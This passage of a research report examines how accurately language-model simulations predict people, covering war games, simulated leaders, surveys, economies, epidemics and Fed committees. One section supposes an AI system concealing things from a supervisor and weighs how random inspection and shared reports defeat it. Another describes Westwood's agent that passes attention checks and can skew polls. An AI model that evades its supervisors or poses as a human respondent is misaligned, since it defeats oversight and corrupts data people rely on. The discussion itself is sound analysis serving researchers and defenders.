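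The models had learned each other's habits from earlier turns, and those habits were least reliable at the decisive moment. An AI planning against people could have the same problem, but we can't tell from the games how often, because the models were predicting other models. The games with different deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not be the only reason for GPT-5.2's change.

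It is also unclear how closely the models' aggression resembles human behaviour. No model in Payne's games chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises a study by Rivera and colleagues in which language models playing the leaders of eight countries also tended to escalate, in no predictable pattern. But in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a few games in which two nuclear powers avoided war. The players used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson gave one side the explicit goal of settling a border dispute on its own terms.

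League and Dawson suggest that the game's rules and goals may cause escalation, rather than the models' own tendencies. Their players also wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, and the researchers say they can't tell which difference mattered. With so few runs, this is a reason for doubt more than a rival finding. It does mean that anyone predicting how a real government would behave has to get its goals right first, and planners often don't know those goals.

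In a larger study, *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), eight models bargained over Greenland in 3,604 completed games, but again no people played the same game. The paper names a comparison with human players as the most important next step. Harper (2026), in *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament*, reports that Marines and other American service members will play against an AI-controlled adversary in simulations with drone swarms and aircraft carriers. The tournament could provide some evidence of whether the system can beat people, but it might do so without behaving like them.

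Some specialists doubt that a more human-like model would solve the problem. Cohen (2026) argues in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that even a model that mirrored human decisions would miss how strange individual people are. Matlin (2026) points out in *Position* that a language model in a war game may determine both what a player attempts and what happens as a result, so the game can seem coherent while having little to do with reality. Matlin opposes using such games for planning or policy unless someone has documented a case for their safety that others can check.

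### Simulated foreign leaders

Intelligence agencies need to predict particular people more than average ones. The Central Intelligence Agency has built a chatbot that lets its analysts question simulated foreign presidents and prime ministers, according to *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (The New York Times, 2025). Analysts have long written profiles of leaders from public information and secret intelligence, and the chatbot helps with that work. The article gives no figures on the chatbot's accuracy.

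Accuracy would be hard to measure. Unlike the participants in Park's study, a president will not take a retest, and makes few decisions of any one kind, often under new circumstances. Much of the available information is public statements, which leaders choose partly for their effect on foreign governments. Even when built from two-hour interviews, Park's digital twins predicted people's choices in simple games for money much less accurately than their survey answers.

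Such a chatbot could still help an analyst prepare for a meeting or notice an overlooked argument. But a fluent answer in a leader's familiar style may seem more informative than it is. An agency could test the chatbot by recording its predictions before real decisions and comparing them with the analysts' own, although collecting enough cases would take years.

### What accuracy does a planner need?

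A planner who can make many attempts often needs only feedback about what works and a rough idea of how a group behaves. Suppose each person has a 1 percent chance of agreeing to a harmful request, independently of the others. If the planner asks 300 people, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent, even though the planner can't predict who will.

There is good evidence that AI systems can use models of people to gain an advantage over them within narrow limits. Dezfouli's adversaries did this over a few minutes of simple choices, and the Diplomacy systems did it in a complex game. Current language models can also roughly predict how groups behave in familiar games and respond to written messages. These successes come from settings with fixed rules or quick feedback, so they do not show that a system could do the same over months in an organisation whose members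 talk to each other.

A planner who must avoid any mistake needs to predict one person's next move. This applies to an AI system trying to conceal something from a particular supervisor, or a government deciding whether a rival will attack. The evidence that language models can make such predictions is much weaker. A person's past moves in the same game help predict the next one, but the errors remain large. None of the war games or simulated leaders described here has been shown to reliably predict a real person's decision in a new crisis.

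The people a planner is working against can partly determine which kind of accuracy it needs. If each of the 300 people also has a 1 percent chance of reporting the request, there is a 95 percent chance that somebody does. If their organisation shares such reports and acts on the first one, the planner can't keep trying and learn from its failures. Supervisors can also choose at random which of a system's actions to inspect, so that they have no habit for the system to exploit, like a seeker who tosses a coin to choose between A and B.

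## When can simulated publics improve policy?

A government planning a reform also has to predict how people will respond. Unlike a planner working against people, it can ask them openly, try the reform in one district first, and change course if the prediction was wrong. The accuracy a simulation needs therefore depends on how the government uses it. Drafting a questionnaire requires the least accuracy, and predicting how a whole economy will react requires the most.

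### Drafting questions and messages

Survey designers can test a draft questionnaire on simulated respondents and look for questions that produce confused answers or the same answer from nearly every respondent. Errors in the simulation do little harm because real people answer the final version. The Baltimore predictions suggest that simulations can help rank questions even when the simulated answers are unrealistic.

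*Psychometric applications of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) accepts this kind of early screening for psychological tests, but not using simulated answers to set a test's cut-off score. Suppose a clinic wants to flag the 5 percent of patients with the highest scores. Human scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, so the cut-off should be about 66. If the simulated scores have the right average but only half the spread, the clinic will set the cut-off at 58 and flag about a fifth of its patients.

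Simulation can also improve surveys of real people. An adaptive questionnaire chooses each participant's next question using a statistical model of earlier participants' answers, but at launch there are none. *Adaptive political surveys and GPT-4* (2025) describes training the statistical model on simulated answers before the questionnaire collects opinions from real people.

A health department can test its messages in a similar way, since strong models often rank messages well by their effect on Americans' attitudes. But it should not treat every simulated effect as real. Hullman and colleagues report that when Cui and colleagues repeated published experiments with language models, some models found significant effects in up to 83 percent of the cases where human participants had shown none. If 10 of 100 draft messages work, and a simulation finds an effect for 8 of those 10 and for 72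 of the other 90, then 80 messages pass the screening and 10 percent of them work, the same rate as choosing at random. The department would do better to rank the messages by simulated effect size and test the top ones on people.

Many public messages have small effects, which are the hardest to screen with simulations. In a study by Manning and colleagues, described by Hullman's team, simulations of situations such as bargaining over a mug correctly predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects, and both mistakes were on smaller effects.

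### Filling in questions nobody asked

A ministry may have a good housing survey that has no question about rent control. A model could use each respondent's other answers to predict how they would have answered one.

Even the most elaborate attempt by Morris and colleagues had large errors on some policy questions. They built 1,000 simulated adults from census records and used about 15,000 earlier interviews to estimate each one's party, ideology, past vote, view of the economy and news habits. GPT-5.4 then estimated how likely each simulated adult was to choose each answer to 16 political questions. The results were off by only 1.8 points on voting intention for Congress, but by 8.8 points on statehood for Washington, D.C., 9.2 on deportation policy and 11.0 on the federal budget. In an earlier test with 52 questions on subjects such as health care and education, the average error was 14.5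 points.

Morris and colleagues call such results "predictions, not measurements of public opinion". A ministry would mostly want these predictions for new policy questions, where the errors were largest. The 15,000 interviews would cost $65,000 to $70,000 on the company's own panel. At that rate, the ministry could ask 1,000 people its missing question for about $4,500.

Even very accurate predictions can misstate how groups differ. Suppose 60 percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans would donate to a cause, and a model predicts correctly for 90 percent of the people in each party. If all its mistakes about Democrats are non-donors it predicts will donate, and all its mistakes about Republicans are donors it predicts won't, it will predict that 70 percent of Democrats and 30 percent of Republicans donate. That doubles the gap between the parties, although the overall donation rate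 is still right if the parties are equally large.

This can happen in realistic analyses too. In a demonstration by Egami and colleagues, cited by Hullman and colleagues, a model's yes-or-no labels were 90 percent accurate. But a regression that used the labels as if they were human data was off by about 30 percent, and its 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time.

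### Forecasting reactions to a reform

A reform changes the conditions under which people made their earlier choices. The Lucas critique, made by the economist Robert Lucas in 1976, is that a relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people adapt.

Income tax provides an example. A standard formula gives the top tax rate that raises the most revenue as

1 ÷ (1 + a × e).

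Here *a* describes how quickly very high incomes become rare, and *e* is the percentage by which people's taxable income rises when they can keep 1 percent more of each extra dollar. Suppose *a* is 1.5 and economists estimated *e* at 0.25 when tax rates were moderate. The formula then gives a top rate of 73 percent. But at that rate, rich people have much more reason to hire tax advisers or move income abroad. If *e* rises to 0.5 as a result, the best rate is 57 percent, so the government has set its tax too high.

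Language models learned from text written under past policies, so the critique applies to them too. They may have an advantage over a regression fitted to one country's data, because they have also learned from descriptions of how people elsewhere avoided taxes or adapted to new rules. But their quantitative predictions of how people will react are often poor. For example, the leading models in *HouseholdBench* greatly overestimated how much of a permanent rise in income households said they would spend.

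Economists usually respond to the critique by modelling what people want instead of what they have done. People's goals may stay the same when a tax changes, so the economist can work out their new behaviour from those goals. This was also the idea behind *Homo silicus*. The forecast then depends on whether the economist has the goals right and has included all the ways people can adapt.

### Simulated economies and epidemics

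*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li et al., 2025) uses a small Llama model to simulate 100 workers and a planner who sets their income tax. The workers' skills follow the distribution of American incomes in census data. Each worker chooses how many hours to work, pays tax, and receives an equal share of the revenue. A worker's utility, a score for how well off they are, rises with income after tax and falls with hours worked. In one version, workers also lose utility when the model predicts that someone with their persona would be dissatisfied with the tax. The planner repeatedly changes the rates, lets the workers adjust, and observes the result.

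In the version with satisfaction, the planner's taxes raised total welfare by 93 percent compared with current American federal rates. A systematic search for better rates, starting from the planner's solution, raised it by 114 percent. Karten and colleagues conclude that such simulations can be used to test policies.

Both percentages describe welfare inside the simulation. The study compares the planner's taxes with economic theory but does not check whether real workers respond to a tax change as the simulated ones do. Some of the responses are also written into the personas. One describes an entrepreneur who works more than 60 hours a week and feels that higher taxes punish success, so this worker can be expected to dislike them. Workers can change only their hours, so they cannot hire a tax adviser or move abroad, the adaptations that caused the trouble in the example above.

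In another version, workers vote each year on whether to replace the planner. Karten and colleagues argue that this mitigates the Lucas critique by letting the rules change with the economy. The vote lets the simulated government react, but it provides no evidence of how real taxpayers would adapt.

Hou, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Can A Society of Generative Agents Simulate Human Behavior*, came closer to testing a simulation against outcomes. They simulated 100 Americans during the COVID-19 pandemic. Each week, the simulated people read news and a government policy, read and wrote social media posts, and said whether they would get vaccinated. The study included weak and strong forms of three policies: cash payments ($10 or $50), local vaccine ambassadors and mandates.

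The researchers first adjusted how much the simulated answers varied, to make the starting share of hesitant people match the 45 percent in a large American survey. Llama 3.1 matched it almost exactly, but GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2 remained more than 20 points away. Some models also failed a basic consistency test, because strengthening certain policies reduced their effect.

Hou and colleagues then ran Llama 3.1 for 35 simulated weeks under each strong policy. The best of the resulting curves followed the real survey with a mean absolute error of 2.82 percent. This is a weak comparison with real outcomes because the researchers had matched the starting level in advance and reported the best of several curves. Real Americans also experienced a mixture of policies, so a curve can follow the overall trend without showing the effect of any one policy.

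Hou and colleagues also compared the simulation's ranking of the six policies with a ranking by 18 researchers in public health and related fields. The two rankings agreed on the order of 13 of the 15 pairs of policies, but this agreement fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. This shows that the model's ranking resembles expert opinion, but the experts could be wrong too. They say their work is not meant as definitive policy guidance.

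Interaction makes errors more serious, because each person's behaviour affects what others do next. Suppose a simulation slightly overestimates how many people will stay at home during an epidemic, so that each infected person infects 0.9 others instead of 1.1. If both start with 100 cases, the tenth round of infection adds 35 cases in the simulation and 259 in reality. Hou and colleagues mention a model of 8.6 million people, by Chopra and colleagues, in which a language model makes some decisions, such as whether to obey a mask mandate. A simulation of that size can still fail if its estimate of how many people will obey is wrong.

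### Simulated committees

The best-tested policy simulations portray officials instead of the public. *FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2026) simulates the twelve voting members of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates. GPT-4o plays each member, using a persona based on the member's biography, speeches and past leanings. The simulated members receive economic data available before the real meeting. They discuss the economy, say which rate they favour, and vote on the chair's proposal.

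Across 218 meetings from 2000 to June 2026, the simulated rate was off by an average of 0.083 percentage points. The simulation correctly predicted whether the committee would raise, cut or hold the rate 91 percent of the time. The real committee changed the rate at 74 of these meetings. From those results, we calculate that always predicting no change would have been off by an average of 0.126 points and right 66 percent of the time.

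The results do not seem to come from recall. GPT-4o could often state past decisions when asked directly, but the simulation's errors were about as large for meetings before GPT-4o's training data ended (0.082 points) as for later ones (0.091). The largest errors were for famous emergency meetings whose outcomes GPT-4o could recall. Forecasts implied by financial market prices would be a harder benchmark, because the Federal Reserve often signals its decisions in advance and the simulated members receive recent speeches and news.

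In *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025), another simulated committee predicted decisions from 2023 and 2024 with 93.75 percent accuracy. That is equivalent to 15 correct out of 16, the number of regular meetings in two years, so the score is encouraging but rests on few cases.

Kazinnik and Sinclair then used their committee for what-if experiments. When a president privately pressed the chair for a particular rate, the other members outvoted the chair. When the president made the same demand in public, the members' own preferred rates moved by about a tenth of what the president asked for. In a scenario with high inflation and a weak economy, replacing four members with historical opponents of low rates changed the year-end rate by 1.68 points. Removing discussion raised the number of dissenting votes by about 40 percent.

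The 218 meetings are weaker evidence for these results than for ordinary forecasts, because a simulation can predict decisions well from public signals and still misjudge how members would respond to pressure they have never faced. The finding that discussion produces agreement deserves particular caution, because simulated groups of voters and military advisers also agreed too readily.

Even if a model could reliably simulate the committee, that would be little evidence that it could simulate the public. The committee has twelve members, who choose from a few likely interest rates and leave a public record of their reasoning, which most citizens don't.

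### Resemblance and calibration

All these studies test whether a simulation resembles economic theory, expert opinion, past survey results or past decisions. Resemblance alone can't support a firm conclusion about a new case. According to Hullman and colleagues, simulated answers can safely replace human ones only if the model did not learn the relevant cases in training and the replacement does not change the averages the researcher uses to calculate the result. A small error that is more common in one group than another breaks the second condition, as in the donor example. To check that condition fully, a researcher would need the human answers that the simulation was supposed to replace.

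Simulated responses that merely resemble human ones are still good enough for exploratory work. Researchers can use them to screen new designs, and Hullman and colleagues suggest simulating published experiments to decide which ones are most worth repeating with people.

Statistical calibration, which includes rectification, permits more because it corrects the simulation with people's answers to the question being studied. The corrected estimate is valid in large samples even if the model is badly biased, as long as the human sample represents the target population and the model did not learn from those answers. But the gain in precision can be small. When Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones, the result was at best as precise as 11,275 human decisions alone.

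A government can get real reactions to a reform that nobody has experienced by piloting it in a few randomly chosen districts. It could then use the simulation to make the pilot's results more precise, but the pilot would provide most of the evidence.

### AI agents that answer surveys

Both methods need answers from real people, and language models are making those harder to get. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that completes online surveys as an invented person. It remembers its earlier answers and adjusts its wording to that person's level of education. It passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 standard attention checks, which survey companies use to catch careless people and simple bots. It could also be instructed to push a poll in one direction, or guess a researcher's hypothesis and give answers that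 supported it.

A few false answers can change a poll's predicted winner in a close race. Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) reports that between 10 and 52 would have been enough in seven major polls in 2024.

Fake respondents also make simulations look more accurate than they are. Suppose a simulation is off by 10 points, but a fifth of the supposedly human sample are AI agents that answer just as the simulation does. The measured error will be only 8 points. If researchers then use this sample to correct the simulation, they will correct it too little.

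Researchers dispute whether AI agents are already common in surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is much easier than staying in a managed panel, where companies check identities and monitor behaviour over time. They also criticise Westwood for withholding the agent's code. One co-author of the reply works for Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's study rejected the reply.

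Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study funded by Prolific that flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies. It flagged around 16 percent of responses from a thirteenth, Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Westwood pointed out that Prolific has a financial interest in the result and that outsiders can't test its detection tool.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, because they also tested people they had met in person. Of 12 tests for AI, they kept the five that nearly all humans passed and many AI agents failed. Among the people tested in person, 2.4 percent failed at least one of the five tests, compared with 6 percent of respondents on Prolific, 19.6 percent on Qualtrics's panel and 41 percent on Mechanical Turk. Some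 of those who failed were probably people who pasted in text or looked up answers. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) reports that 45 percent of Prolific participants in a pilot copied or pasted text on a page with an open question, which may or may not have involved AI.

Zhang and colleagues also had an expert build an agent with full knowledge of their tests. They never detected it, but each survey cost $6.23 to complete and paid participants only $1, so using the agent to earn money would lose money. A political group does not need to make a profit, and 52 false answers would cost it about $324. Getting that many false accounts past a company's identity checks would be harder.

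Panels that select their members at random from the population are better protected than websites where anyone can sign up, because an attacker can't volunteer, but a real member could still let an AI agent answer for them. Good human data may therefore become more expensive just as researchers need it to check simulations.

### Prediction and consultation

Whether an official should act on a simulation depends on more than its accuracy. A council could correctly predict that residents will oppose a new road without consulting them. But in a consultation, residents can learn about the plan, raise a problem that no survey asked about, and change their minds after hearing their neighbours. They can also give or refuse their agreement, which a prediction can't do for them.

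Supporters of simulation can reply that officials discard most options before they consult anyone. A council that can put only three bus routes to its residents could first simulate reactions to 40, and might find that a route it would not otherwise have considered would suit people who work at night. Residents would still make the choice, but from a better set of options.

The reply is persuasive when simulation adds options, but less so when it removes them, because residents can't defend a route they never hear about. Hullman and colleagues discuss a related danger that Messeri and Crockett call an "illusion of exploratory breadth". Researchers may believe they have explored every possibility when they have explored only those that a model handles well. The groups that models simulate badly would be most likely to lose a good option. A council can reduce this risk by publishing the routes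 it dropped and letting residents add them back.

Polling organisations take different positions on simulated opinion. Deane (2026), in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*, says that only real people answer Pew's surveys and that Pew does not use AI to create or model public opinion. It does use AI to write code and categorise written answers. Gallup is more open to the idea. Morris and colleagues report that in 2026 it announced research into whether simulated respondents could work for its business. NORC's *Human Data Remain Essential in the Age of Synthetic Respondents* describes both promise and pitfalls in the technology, but argues that trustworthy research still needs high-quality human data. All three organisations depend on human surveys for their livelihood, so they have an interest in the outcome as well as expertise.

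The American Association for Public Opinion Research, the main professional body for pollsters in the United States, requires its members to disclose how they selected respondents and collected answers. Under that rule, a member could not present simulated answers as a survey of people. Disclosure lets readers ask which of the following checks have been done, but it does not make a simulation accurate.

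| Use | Accuracy it needs | State of the evidence | Check before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting questions | A rough ranking of questions | Promising, but mainly from one American survey | Pilot the questions on people |
| Pretesting public messages | The ranking of treatment effects | Good for Americans' attitudes, weak for behaviour and for the size of effects | Test the leading messages in a randomised experiment |
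| Filling in unasked questions | The distribution of answers and the relations among them | Good for a few familiar political questions, poor for most new ones | Ask a random sample and correct the simulation |
| Predicting a committee's decision | The decision itself | Good for ordinary interest-rate meetings, untested for what-if experiments | Record forecasts before each meeting and compare them with market forecasts |
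| Forecasting reactions to a reform | The treatment effect on behaviour after people adapt | Weak, with exaggerated reactions to changes in income | Try the reform in randomly chosen places |
| Simulating an economy or epidemic | Individual reactions and how they influence one another over time | Mostly comparisons with theory, expert opinion or a single past trend | Reproduce the effects of several past policies that played no part in building the simulation, then introduce the new policy in stages |
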